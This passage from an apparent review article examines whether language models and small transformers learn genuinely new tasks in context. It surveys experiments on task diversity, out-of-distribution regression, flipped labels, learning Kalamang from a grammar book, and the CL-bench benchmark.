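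Theory for the urn setting supports the view that generalization eventually fades. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive how much data each predictor requires without fitting any constants to networks. To store D urns with K colours each, a learner must estimate about D × K numbers, which takes at least a comparable number of training tokens. The add-one rule belongs to a family of simple maps from colour counts to forecasts, and this family has only K² adjustable numbers however many urns there are. With 512 urns and 32 colours, storing the urns means estimating 16,384 numbers, while the simple family has 1,024, so a network should learn the general rule first. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that stored urns must replace the general rule as the training data grow, unless something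 limits the network's parameters or its training.

They also object to the word "memorizing" and call the predictor "specialised" instead. It stores the urns rather than the training sequences, and it forecasts new draws from those urns very well.

A limit on the network's capacity may be enough to make generalization last. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a finite list of Markov chains whose states are directly visible. The networks learned to generalize fully only when the list had more than about 94 chains, and with moderately long lists they later drifted towards memorizing. The time before this drift grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold, above which the network cannot store the chains reliably and keeps generalizing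 indefinitely. They could not observe this directly, because no run is long enough to rule out a later change.

Gibson and colleagues also identified the parts of the network responsible for each behaviour. Generalizing networks used an induction circuit, a pair of attention steps that find earlier occurrences of the current state and predict what followed them. Memorizing networks averaged information about neighbouring states into a single internal vector, then used it to retrieve the transition probabilities of one of the training chains. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain. This fits the selection reading almost literally, since the prompt picks out a task already in the weights. The induction circuit works directly from the counts in the prompt and needs no list of tasks.

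The lower threshold depended on which circuit developed first. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold. The number of tasks required for generalization therefore depends on both the data and the training process, so a threshold measured on one small network is weak evidence of how many tasks a large language model needs.

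### Where the wider prior comes from

In reply, Wurgaft and colleagues keep the Bayesian description but drop the idea that the prior is the pretraining distribution. In their model, a bias towards simple predictors can lead a network to give weight to tasks that never occurred in training, even though the memorizing predictor almost always fits the training data better. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two candidate predictors themselves, knowing the distribution from which they had drawn the tasks. Their formula describes how a network divides its weight between the two, but does not explain why training finds ridge regression out of all the simple rules that fit the data imperfectly.

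Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer an explanation in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They study kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs under a fixed measure of similarity. With more data, this method learns increasingly complicated polynomial parts of its target, which here is the memorizing predictor because that fits the training data best. The simplest part uses only the average training task. The next important part, a cubic expression, is approximately ridge regression. Higher-order parts depend on finer details of the list of training tasks and pull the prediction towards individual tasks. On this account, the learner generalizes because it underfits, having learned the simple parts of the memorizing predictor but not yet the rest.

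The one-dimensional example helps explain this. The slopes 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as a standard normal distribution. If a forecast has to be a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, the best weights depend only on the mean and variance of the training slopes, so they are the weights of ridge regression, which forecasts 2.67 for the line with slope 3. A learner needs a more complicated function of the outputs to exploit the fact that every training slope is exactly 1 or −1. Two training tasks can therefore be enough to teach ridge regression to a learner that is limited to simple functions.

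Turnbull and Simon built a similar case with three coefficients and only four training tasks, chosen to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and showed no memorization after a billion training samples. They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks with eight coefficients, changing only the finer statistics of the task list. Transformers trained on tasks drawn from a normal distribution approached ridge regression and later memorized the tasks. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the list's excess kurtosis, a measure of how its tails differ from those of a normal distribution, to 30% of its original value, memorization began later. When they removed the excess kurtosis, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training.

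All these runs used the same number of tasks, so that number is only a rough guide to whether a network will generalize. A long random list of tasks helps largely because its statistics come to resemble those of the distribution it was drawn from. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also finds that more tasks narrow the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones, both for kernel methods and for models that learn their own features.

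A transformer may learn more than the mean and variance of the task distribution before it memorizes the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and found a threshold in the same range. They report that networks above it approached the best predictor for Laplace tasks, which is not ridge regression. The underfitting account would then need to include some statistics beyond mean and variance, at least for transformers.

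The network's effective prior in these experiments combines what the training tasks have in common with a preference for simple functions. Both are in the weights before the network receives a prompt. When such a network solves an unseen regression task, it uses the prompt to select from a range of tasks that training had already made wider than the list of training tasks. The new tasks still came from the same distribution as the training tasks, whereas *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports generalization to regions where the training distribution has zero density.

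## Can a model learn tasks outside the range or kind it was trained on?

A test task can come from the same family as the training tasks but fall outside their range, as when a network trained on lines with slopes between −1 and 1 receives points from a line with slope 3. It can also be a new kind of function, such as a parabola. The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues tested neither case. Networks have generally performed better outside the training range than on new kinds of function, though researchers define the two differently.

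### The far side of the sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used linear functions of ten inputs to test tasks from new regions. Each task is a list of ten coefficients whose squares add up to one, so it is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They picked one point as the pole and drew training tasks only from the cap of points within a chosen angle of it, called the half-angle. They drew a fresh task for every training sequence, so the network had no fixed list of tasks to memorize. They trained twelve networks on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180°, where 180° is the whole sphere.

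Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks from their own cap but poorly on tasks beyond it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even within 5° of the opposite pole. With output noise of variance 0.25, this change occurred at about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of a ten-dimensional sphere's surface, since most of that surface lies near the equator. This coverage does not explain the threshold, because the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 per cent. The threshold was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

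A Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the training distribution could not solve the tasks on the far side of the sphere, because its estimate is the posterior mean, a weighted average of the tasks in the cap. Goddard and colleagues write that this average always stays in the cap. Strictly, an average of points on the surface can lie inside the sphere, but it cannot cross the plane through the cap's edge.

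For example, suppose each task is a direction on a circle, and the prior covers only directions within 120° of north. If the true task points due south, the nearest tasks the prior covers are 60° away on either side. The average of those two points south but has half the correct length, so the reasoner predicts at best half the correct output, however many examples the prompt contains. The same limit holds in ten dimensions. If the prior covers directions within 135° of north instead, the limit rises to 71 per cent.

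Without noise, this reasoner cannot make a prediction for tasks on the far side, because ten examples determine the ten coefficients exactly and no task in the cap fits the examples. The noisy experiment is a better test because noise makes every prompt possible under the training prior. With noise, networks trained on wide enough caps still solved the far-side tasks.

Above the threshold, the networks predicted about as accurately as ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the examples and gives no region extra weight. Networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares within their cap when the prompt was short. They had learned a strong prior that made their predictions better on tasks from the cap but worse on all others. Goddard and colleagues do not establish which prior would reproduce the performance they measured outside the cap.

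They also trained 480 networks on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, varying both the length of the list and the width of the cap. Three phases appeared:

| Training tasks | New tasks from the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Enough, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Enough, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first boundary resembles the diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues. Beyond it, both the number of tasks and their spread matter. The boundary for success near the opposite pole ran diagonally across the grid, so these two kinds of task diversity interact. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions at about 135° in a classification task, and at 60° or 135° in small nonlinear networks, where the angle depended on how they drew the parameters.

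### Directions that never varied in training

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* offers a theory of which new tasks a network can learn. Suppose half the training tasks depend only on the first two of six inputs and half only on the next two, so no task combines the two pairs or uses the last two inputs. The paper proves that the best single-layer network with linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention step, learns any combination of the first four inputs from a long enough prompt, including combinations that mix the two pairs. The network therefore generalizes to the span of the training tasks, which is everything that adding and rescaling them can produce.

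The network does not learn to use inputs that never affected the output in training. If a test task lies at an angle θ to the span of the training tasks, a share sin²θ of the output's variance remains as error, however long the prompt is. That share is a quarter at 30° and the whole variance at 90°. Small GPT-2 networks showed the same pattern in both cases.

This theory does not explain the 120° threshold. Even a 15° cap contains tasks in ten independent directions, which span the whole space, so the theory predicts that a model trained on any cap will succeed on the opposite side of the sphere. The mismatch may arise because a full transformer can exploit the detailed shape of the training distribution, while a single linear-attention layer cannot. On a narrow cap, exploiting that shape considerably improves the transformer's predictions from short prompts. This explanation would fit Turnbull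 and Simon's finding that learners limited to simple functions keep generalizing, but it does not predict an angle of 120° either.

### A parabola treated as a line

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained three GPT-2 networks, each on one kind of function of 20 inputs, and tested them on all three kinds. The kinds were linear functions, weighted sums of the squared inputs, and small neural networks. Each network learned new functions of the kind it was trained on almost perfectly. On the other two kinds, its error approached that of a model of its training kind (a linear model, for the network trained on linear functions) fitted to the prompt's examples by gradient descent.

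With one input, for example, the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the parabola y = x². The best-fitting line through the origin has slope Σxy ÷ Σx² = (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8) ÷ 10 = 0, so it predicts 0 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. More points from the parabola don't help, just as more flips didn't help the reasoner who lacked the 0.2 coin.

The networks trained on linear functions and on sums of squares also showed double descent, with error peaking when an unfamiliar prompt contained exactly 20 examples. With 20 adjustable coefficients, a linear fit can pass through 20 points exactly. If the points don't come from a linear function, this usually requires extreme coefficients, which give very poor predictions elsewhere. With more examples, the fit can no longer pass through every point, and its coefficients become less extreme. Unfamiliar input alone wouldn't explain a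 peak at 20 examples, so the peak is good evidence that these networks were fitting functions of the kind they were trained on.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on up to a million linear functions, far more than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, but adding more linear functions did not improve performance on the other kinds of function. They argue that the shift in the earlier experiment was too small to show adaptation to a new distribution.

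The network trained on all three kinds of function behaved roughly as if it selected among them. On four further kinds, including cubic functions and sums of linear and squared terms, it was about as accurate as the best of the three networks trained on a single kind. That was always the one trained on small neural networks, whose functions are flexible enough to approximate many others. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mixture of linear tasks, that the ideal predictor shifts weight towards the training component with the lower error on the prompt, provided the components' inputs match the prompt's equally well.

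### Two tests on Llama

Wang and colleagues ran related tests on Llama-3-8B, an open language model released by Meta in 2024. In one, the answers to ordinary tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating into French, were spelled backwards. For example, "big" might be paired with "llams", the reverse of "small". The model more often reversed the query word, giving "gib", than the correct answer. Both tasks are rare in ordinary text, but reversing the query word is presumably less rare.

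In the other test, a random rule sorted words into ten classes, each with its own label word. Llama represents every word or word piece as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the rule used only the first 30. The model's accuracy stayed near 10 per cent, the level expected from random guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten labelled words up to 20 times, because the model then only had to find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy its label. Llama-2-7B gave similar results.

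Wang and colleagues conclude that language models may be better at retrieval than at learning new mappings. To check that the rule was learnable, they trained a GPT-2 network on a smaller version of the task, and it succeeded. But a rule based on 30 arbitrary coordinates has nothing to do with what the words mean, and a person reading the prompt could not find it either. The rule also has 300 unknown numbers, so even a suitable statistical method would need many examples. The failure is therefore weak evidence about new rules that a reader could recognise. Both models are also small by current standards.

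A synthetic experiment separates new labels from new rules more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained networks to compute a linear function of the input and then find the matching label in the prompt. Networks trained on enough different labels could handle labels they had never seen. But the networks failed when the hidden function became quadratic, even though the correct label appeared in the prompt.

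### Mixtures and combinations

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied networks trained on a mixture of two classes of function. One mixture contained linear functions of 20 inputs, half using every input and half using only two. The network identified the class from the examples in a prompt and predicted almost as well as a network trained on that class alone.

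Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, compared such a network with the exact Bayesian predictor. In their mixture, the first coefficient of a linear function was 3 in one class and −3 in the other. The coefficients implied by the network's predictions were almost identical to the posterior mean at every prompt length. They point out that a single weighted average over both classes can recognise the class and solve the task together, so the network need not do them in separate steps.

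Combinations of function classes were harder. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves of one input, then tested it on weighted sums of a line and a cosine. It predicted reasonably well when one part dominated, but erratically when both contributed substantially. A Bayesian learner whose prior excluded these sums would settle on the best available fit, so misspecification alone does not explain the erratic predictions. A network trained only on lines behaved more like such a learner, with predictions close to the line of best fit.

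The same paper also reports a failure on cosines, a family the network was trained on. The training cosines had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions were good for moderately rare frequencies but poor for extreme ones. The extreme frequencies were still within the prior's support, because the training distribution gave every positive frequency some density. A prior probability of one in ten million is a handicap of about 23 bits, which an ideal Bayesian would need only a few noise-free points to overcome. Support under the pretraining prior therefore does not guarantee that a network can learn a task.

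Panwar and colleagues had more success with what they call unseen function classes. Ten inputs have 55 pairwise products, including squares. Each class used a particular set of ten of these products, and each function in the class was a weighted sum of those ten. They trained networks on between 10 and 5,000 such sets and tested them on others from the roughly 29 billion possible.

Networks trained on few sets did poorly on new ones, but as the number of training sets grew, they approached the accuracy of Lasso, a regression method that considers all 55 products but favours solutions in which most have a coefficient of zero. Their accuracy on the training sets also fell, until they did equally well on training sets and new ones. The Bayesian predictor for the training distribution would have continued to do better on the training sets. Like the networks of Raventós and colleagues, these networks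 behaved as if their prior were broader than the training distribution.

### What makes a function a new kind?

Panwar and colleagues report generalization to unseen classes, while Wang and Yadlowsky and their colleagues report little or none. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups define "new" differently.

Goddard and colleagues suggest one way their noise-free experiment differs from Yadlowsky and colleagues' combinations. In the noise-free experiment, ten examples determine the coefficients, which determine the next output, so the correct forecast for a long enough prompt doesn't depend on which region the task came from. Only the mix of prompts changes between training and testing, whereas in Yadlowsky and colleagues' combinations the correct forecast for a given prompt also changes.

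This suggests a working definition in which a task belongs to a new region if some procedure that solves the training tasks also solves it, and is a new kind if it needs a different procedure. Least squares works on the whole sphere, so a network that has learned it on one side doesn't need to learn anything more for the other. By this definition, Panwar and colleagues' unseen classes belong to new regions, because Lasso on the same 55 products solves them all.

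Names such as "linear" and "quadratic" are less useful. Someone could describe Wang and colleagues' linear functions as polynomials whose squared terms have coefficients of zero, which would make quadratic functions a new region of the polynomials. By the span theorem, the networks would still fail, because the squared terms never varied in training and so the networks never learned to use them.

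The result for the sum of a line and a cosine doesn't contradict that theorem, even though both parts occurred in training, because the theorem covers weighted sums of fixed terms, where only the weights are unknown. A cosine's frequency is also unknown, and changing it does more than rescale a fixed term. No least-squares procedure on a short list of terms solves both lines and cosines, so the network may have learned separate methods with no way to combine them. Panwar and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had seen sums of ten terms in every training example. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

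The definition also does not determine which procedure a network will learn. Given enough examples, least squares solves every task in a 90° cap, but the networks trained on that cap learned a narrower procedure. An experimenter can therefore know that a suitable general procedure exists without being able to predict whether a network will learn it.

As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, success in new regions is evidence against equating the prior with the training distribution, but not against closure. The failures on new kinds of task are roughly what closure predicts, and the double-descent peak makes Wang and colleagues' version of this result especially convincing. But apart from the Llama tests, all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on a few families of functions.

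A more recent experiment shows that a task from a new region can look like a new kind of task. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), a transformer receives points from an unknown distribution and generates more like them. When the points formed a smiling mouth, a shape absent from its training data, it generated new points along the same curve, so it was not simply recalling a training shape. But a general procedure that places new points close to the given ones would work for almost any curve, so the network may not have needed a new hypothesis for this one.

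### When the prompt supplies the prior

If a fixed prior limits what a network can learn, one remedy is to make the prior an input. Zhu and colleagues do this by placing related datasets at the start of the prompt. To check that the network uses these datasets as information about the prior rather than as extra data about the new task, they changed only those datasets. The network's forecasts stayed much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the true prior than to those of one who pooled all the data as if it came from a single task.

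Training still determines the range of priors the network can infer. Zhu and colleagues tested this limit with priors whose tails were heavier than any in training, which makes extreme coefficients more common. A network trained only on a prior close to the normal distribution handled moderately heavy tails. It did worse once the tails were so heavy that the prior's variance or mean was undefined, and it needed heavier tails in training to handle those priors. Zhu and colleagues describe extrapolation beyond the training support as "possible but fundamentally bounded."

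A hierarchical Bayesian method restricted to the same training priors succeeded and failed in almost the same cases, so the extrapolation in this experiment is not evidence that the model departs from Bayes' rule. The training priors all give some weight to every possible set of coefficients, so the test tasks were improbable but not impossible.

In the weather experiment, related datasets made forecasts for the second half of the year much worse, partly because of the network's design. In a version that ignored the order of the related datasets, adding two of them raised the average log loss from −0.58 to −0.20, a far smaller increase than in the original network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the original network relied on correlations between datasets that held in the first half of the year but not in the second.

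### Reaching a new task in steps

Bayes' rule can never select a task with zero prior probability, but a network can still carry out such a task in steps. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) consider a task that is a chain of K simpler tasks, each with positive prior probability. At each step, the network receives the current intermediate result and examples of that step alone, so it only has to identify a familiar task.

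With N examples, their bound on the final error is

Σₖ (βₖ × exp(−αₖN) + εₖ)

where k runs over the steps. αₖ measures how quickly the examples distinguish step k from other familiar tasks, βₖ collects difficulties that do not depend on the number of examples, and εₖ is the network's own departure from the ideal predictor. More examples shrink only the first term. If ten steps each have a remaining error of 0.02, the bound is 0.2, and a single poorly learned step can ruin the whole chain.

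They illustrated this by having Llama-3.2-3B add seven-digit numbers. The model could already reliably add numbers of up to five digits, and they trained it further on six-digit addition. A plan for seven-digit addition can then split off the last digit of each number. For 3,456,789 + 2,345,678, the model adds 345,678 and 234,567 to get 580,245, multiplies by ten, and adds 9 + 8 = 17 to get 5,802,467. When the model had practised every operation in the plan, its confidence in the correct output stayed fairly steady from step to step. When the plan included seven-digit additions, the model did worse than when it answered directly.

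This is only a modest test of the theory, since the model received 10,000 additional training examples for each operation in the successful plan. It does show why a model may still be able to solve a task when its prior on the complete task is zero. Similarly, Hahn and Goyal's networks solved unfamiliar combinations of functions after seeing the intermediate results. But in both cases someone other than the model had worked out how to divide the task. Tong and colleagues set aside the question of how a model could discover a plan for itself.

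## Do language models learn new labels, rules and languages from a prompt?

Nobody can list all the tasks in the web text used to pretrain a large language model, so researchers look for tasks that the model could not have learned from it. The easiest way to make one is to change the labels of a familiar task. For example, if a prompt contains film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the experimenter can scramble the labels, swap them or replace them with meaningless words.

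*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used such changes to separate two abilities, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a known task from the examples and then relies on what it learned about that task in pretraining. In task learning, the model picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not learn in pretraining.

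"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. It separated recognizing a task familiar from pretraining from learning a new mapping between inputs and labels. To isolate recognition, it drew each example's label at random from the task's own labels. In a sentiment task, such a prompt still shows that the model should judge sentiment, but not which reviews are positive. To isolate learning, it consistently replaced each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol. Accuracy with random labels was well above chance but did not improve with larger models or more examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary replacements improved with both.

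"Learning" here means only matching new labels to a distinction the model could already make. A model that labels positive reviews "7" and negative ones "3" has picked up a pairing that the pretraining data is unlikely to have contained, but it could already tell positive reviews from negative ones. The experiment cannot show whether a model could learn a new distinction.

### One prior, two modes

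Recognition and learning can come from the same mechanism. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee derive both from one Bayesian predictor. Its prior over regression tasks is a mixture of normal distributions, each representing a cluster of similar tasks. Examples in the prompt change the relative weights of the clusters, which they call task retrieval. The examples also move the estimate within each cluster towards the data, which they call task learning.

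In a variant of the earlier case, the line again has slope 3, and the prior has two clusters of slopes, centred on 1 and −1, each with variance 0.1. The output noise has variance 0.25, and every example has x = 1 and y = 3. Retrieval is almost complete after two examples, when the odds in favour of the cluster around 1 are about 400 billion to one. Learning takes many more examples, as the estimated slope is 1.89 after two, 2.60 after ten and 2.95 after a hundred.

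Like skill learning in Mao and colleagues' survey, task learning in this sense is compatible with a closed space, because the prior gave a slope of 3 some weight from the start.

Lin and Lee use the model to explain why predictions are sometimes worse with a few examples than with none, as Xie and colleagues had observed. A short prompt can lead the model to retrieve the wrong cluster, and only a longer one corrects the error. They also predict that examples with wrong labels can help in a short prompt, because they can still indicate the right task, but stop helping in a long one, because the language model starts to learn the wrong labels.

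### Random and flipped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work and seemed to show that language models learn little new from a prompt. The researchers tested six models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, typically with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, accuracy fell by an average of only 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered accuracy more. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

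This fits the selection reading, but random labels are a weak test of learning. In a two-label task, about half of them are correct by chance, and they follow no other rule that the model could learn. Even a reasoner who paid close attention to the labels might decide that someone had marked the reviews carelessly and keep judging sentiment as before.

Flipped labels do give a model a rule that competes with what it learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled positive reviews "negative" and vice versa, and made similar swaps in other tasks. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50 per cent. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. One of OpenAI's larger instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002, scored 90.3 per cent with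 correct labels and 22.5 per cent when every label was flipped, which means it followed the prompt's rule on most items.

When Jerry Wei and colleagues used labels such as "foo" and "bar", larger models performed better than small ones. Instruction tuning made models rely more on the usual meanings of labels and made them less likely to follow examples with flipped labels.

These results rule out a simple version of the selection reading, in which the prompt only retrieves a task together with its usual labels. The prompt could still select a combination of familiar operations, such as judging the sentiment and then giving the opposite answer. Web text contains plenty of irony, games and puzzles that reverse the meanings of words, so this combination may have had a small positive prior probability. Another test comes closer to a new mapping by having the models classify lists of numbers using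 a random linear rule. The largest Codex model did clearly better than guessing with 16 numbers per item, but so does a general procedure such as copying the label of the most similar example.

### Do the old preferences go away?

A model's predicted probabilities can change a lot without changing its accuracy. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct, but the log loss rises from 0.15 to 0.74 bits. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore examined probabilities as well as accuracy. They found that random labels in the prompt made the predicted probabilities of LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models worse in almost every setting. These included many settings where accuracy barely changed, so the models were using the labels there too.

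They also built a task whose answers could not have been in the training data. They gave the models private messages between two of the researchers and asked who wrote each one. Accuracy rose above chance as the prompt included more labelled messages. This is good evidence that a model can learn a mapping it has never seen, but weaker evidence that it can learn a new kind of task, because training on web text probably already teaches a model to tell writers apart by their style and subject matter.

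When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, the models' predictions moved towards the new rule but levelled off at lower confidence than under the normal labels. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but did not remove the gap. When the rule changed halfway through the prompt, the models gave more weight to the later examples, whereas a learner that treated the examples as exchangeable would have weighted both halves equally.

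An ideal Bayesian that gave the flipped rule a prior above zero would not level off like this. Suppose it starts out considering the normal rule a million times as probable as the flipped one, and expects 90 per cent of labels to follow whichever rule is in force. Each flipped example then multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped rule by nine, so after seven examples the flipped rule is the more probable one. If the flipped rule had a prior of zero, the forecasts should not have moved towards it at all, so the partial shift doesn't fit that case well either.

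A short memory is one possible explanation. The discounting updater that best matched Llama-3.1-8B's coin forecasts never retained more than about eight flips of evidence. If a model discounted labelled examples as heavily, and each example multiplied the odds by only 1.5, together they could shift the odds by a factor of at most about 30, far too little to overcome odds of a million to one. This explanation is consistent with Kossen and colleagues' finding about later examples, but they did not test it.

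Results with longer prompts suggest that the plateau was not a fixed limit. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window holds thousands of examples. On a financial sentiment task, swapped or abstract labels gave much lower accuracy than normal ones when the prompt was short, but most of the difference disappeared with more examples. When classifying lists of numbers by a linear rule, the model was almost as accurate as a nearest-neighbour method, which labels each item like the examples most similar to it.

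It is less clear that the model forms a general rule from so many examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) let each example attend only to a small block of others, while the test item could attend to all of them. Most of the benefit of long prompts remained, and they conclude that the gains come largely from looking up similar examples. If so, a model can use a mapping that was never in its training data by applying a lookup procedure it learned in training. Llama-3-8B's results on arbitrary word classes also suggest lookup, since it succeeded only when the test words appeared in the prompt.

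### A language from one grammar book

A new language gives a model much more to learn than a swapped label does. Kalamang is spoken by fewer than 200 people, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and is almost absent from the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. The table compares the best model with a person who had learned from the same materials.

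| Direction | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Most models of the time could fit only selected passages of the book in their prompts. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns the rules of Kalamang from the explanations in a grammar book. They separated the explanations from the book's translated example sentences and gave the model each part alone. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences, and they found no evidence that the explanations helped. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A small conventional translation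 model trained on the Kalamang sentences did about as well as the language model with the book.

Grammatical information was more useful when the task was about grammar. A short summary of a language's structural features helped the model judge whether sentences were grammatical and label the parts of words. The model could therefore make some use of the explanations, even though they did not improve its translations.

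The Kalamang words were almost certainly new to the model, and it could use them only because the prompt gave their meanings. But translating with a word list and parallel sentences is a familiar task, and many features of Kalamang grammar, such as putting the verb last, also occur in widely spoken languages. Neither study separately tests whether a model can learn a new kind of rule, which would require a language with a construction found in no language the model had seen, and test sentences that depend on that construction.

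### Accuracy on unseen tasks

The label and translation studies each vary one or two features of the prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2026) ran a large-scale analysis that removed or accounted for memorisation, pretraining, shifts in the data distribution, and the style and wording of the prompt. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how far it extends. In the experiments, it was effective but had a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

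As the number of examples grew, accuracy came to depend little on the model, the prompt style or the distribution of the examples. The models relied on regularities in the prompt, which left them sensitive to changes in the data's distribution, especially when they were prompted to write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting). They also had quite different accuracies on formally similar tasks.

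This last result is the most informative about whether models learn something new. A learner that had worked out the rules should do about equally well on tasks with the same formal structure. An uneven prior could explain some of the variation, since a familiar-looking version of a task needs fewer examples, but for an ideal Bayesian that advantage should fade with more examples. De Wynter's explanation is that predicting one token at a time encodes the examples in an ad hoc way that is not robust. Under either explanation, failure on an unseen task does not show that the correct rule was outside the model's hypothesis space.

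### Invented laws, games and manuals

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released in February, uses long documents instead of short lists of examples. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and each context took experts about 20 hours to prepare. Some contexts contain invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, or use obscure and very recent documents. A model might have to decide a case under the invented laws, or write a flight plan for a delivery drone using only the commands in an invented manual.

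A grading model checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, with an average of 16.6 per task. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 per cent of tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent.

To check that the tasks depend on the documents, Dou and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 without them. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that it solved 0.9 per cent of 1,000 sampled tasks, compared with 23.7 per cent when it had the documents. This is strong evidence that the model takes the necessary information from the prompt, but weaker evidence about the hypothesis space. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge as new and the reasoning as something the model already has. A fictional country's laws still consist of statutes, precedents and penalties, so applying them can be a new combination of familiar parts.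 The altered material is closer to a flipped label, because the model has to set aside a definition it knows.

In one category, models must discover patterns in data or work inside a simulated environment. The average success rate was 11.8 per cent, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer laws than to apply stated ones. The detailed results support this only in part, because GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the experimental data tasks, which require extracting a law from measurements. That was higher than its overall average. It solved 16.8 per cent of the observational data tasks, and most models solved less than 11 per cent of the simulation tasks. The category also has the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens against 10,400 for the whole benchmark, and success rates fell as inputs got longer.

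### Why the scores are low, and where they stand

A model can score low on CL-bench and still have learned a good deal, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every requirement. A model that met each requirement independently with a probability of 92 per cent would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting met 76 per cent of the individual requirements but solved 22.6 per cent of the tasks.

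Of all the requirements, 55 per cent were local rules, such as a prescribed warning message or a fixed order of steps, 23 per cent concerned content, and the rest were unclear. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in three quarters of them that requirement was a local rule. The user's question seldom mentioned these rules, but nearly all could be traced to the document.

Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the rules its answer must follow, write the answer, check it against the list and fix any violations. The lists covered 94 per cent of the graders' local rules, and the share of solved tasks rose to 28.1 per cent. With a list written for a different task, the model scored below its starting level. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, obtained a similar gain, from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent, by having several copies of a model test one another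 on a document and write down the procedures they had missed. Neither method added information about the document. The model could extract many of the rules but did not reliably do so while answering, which is a different problem from being unable to represent them.

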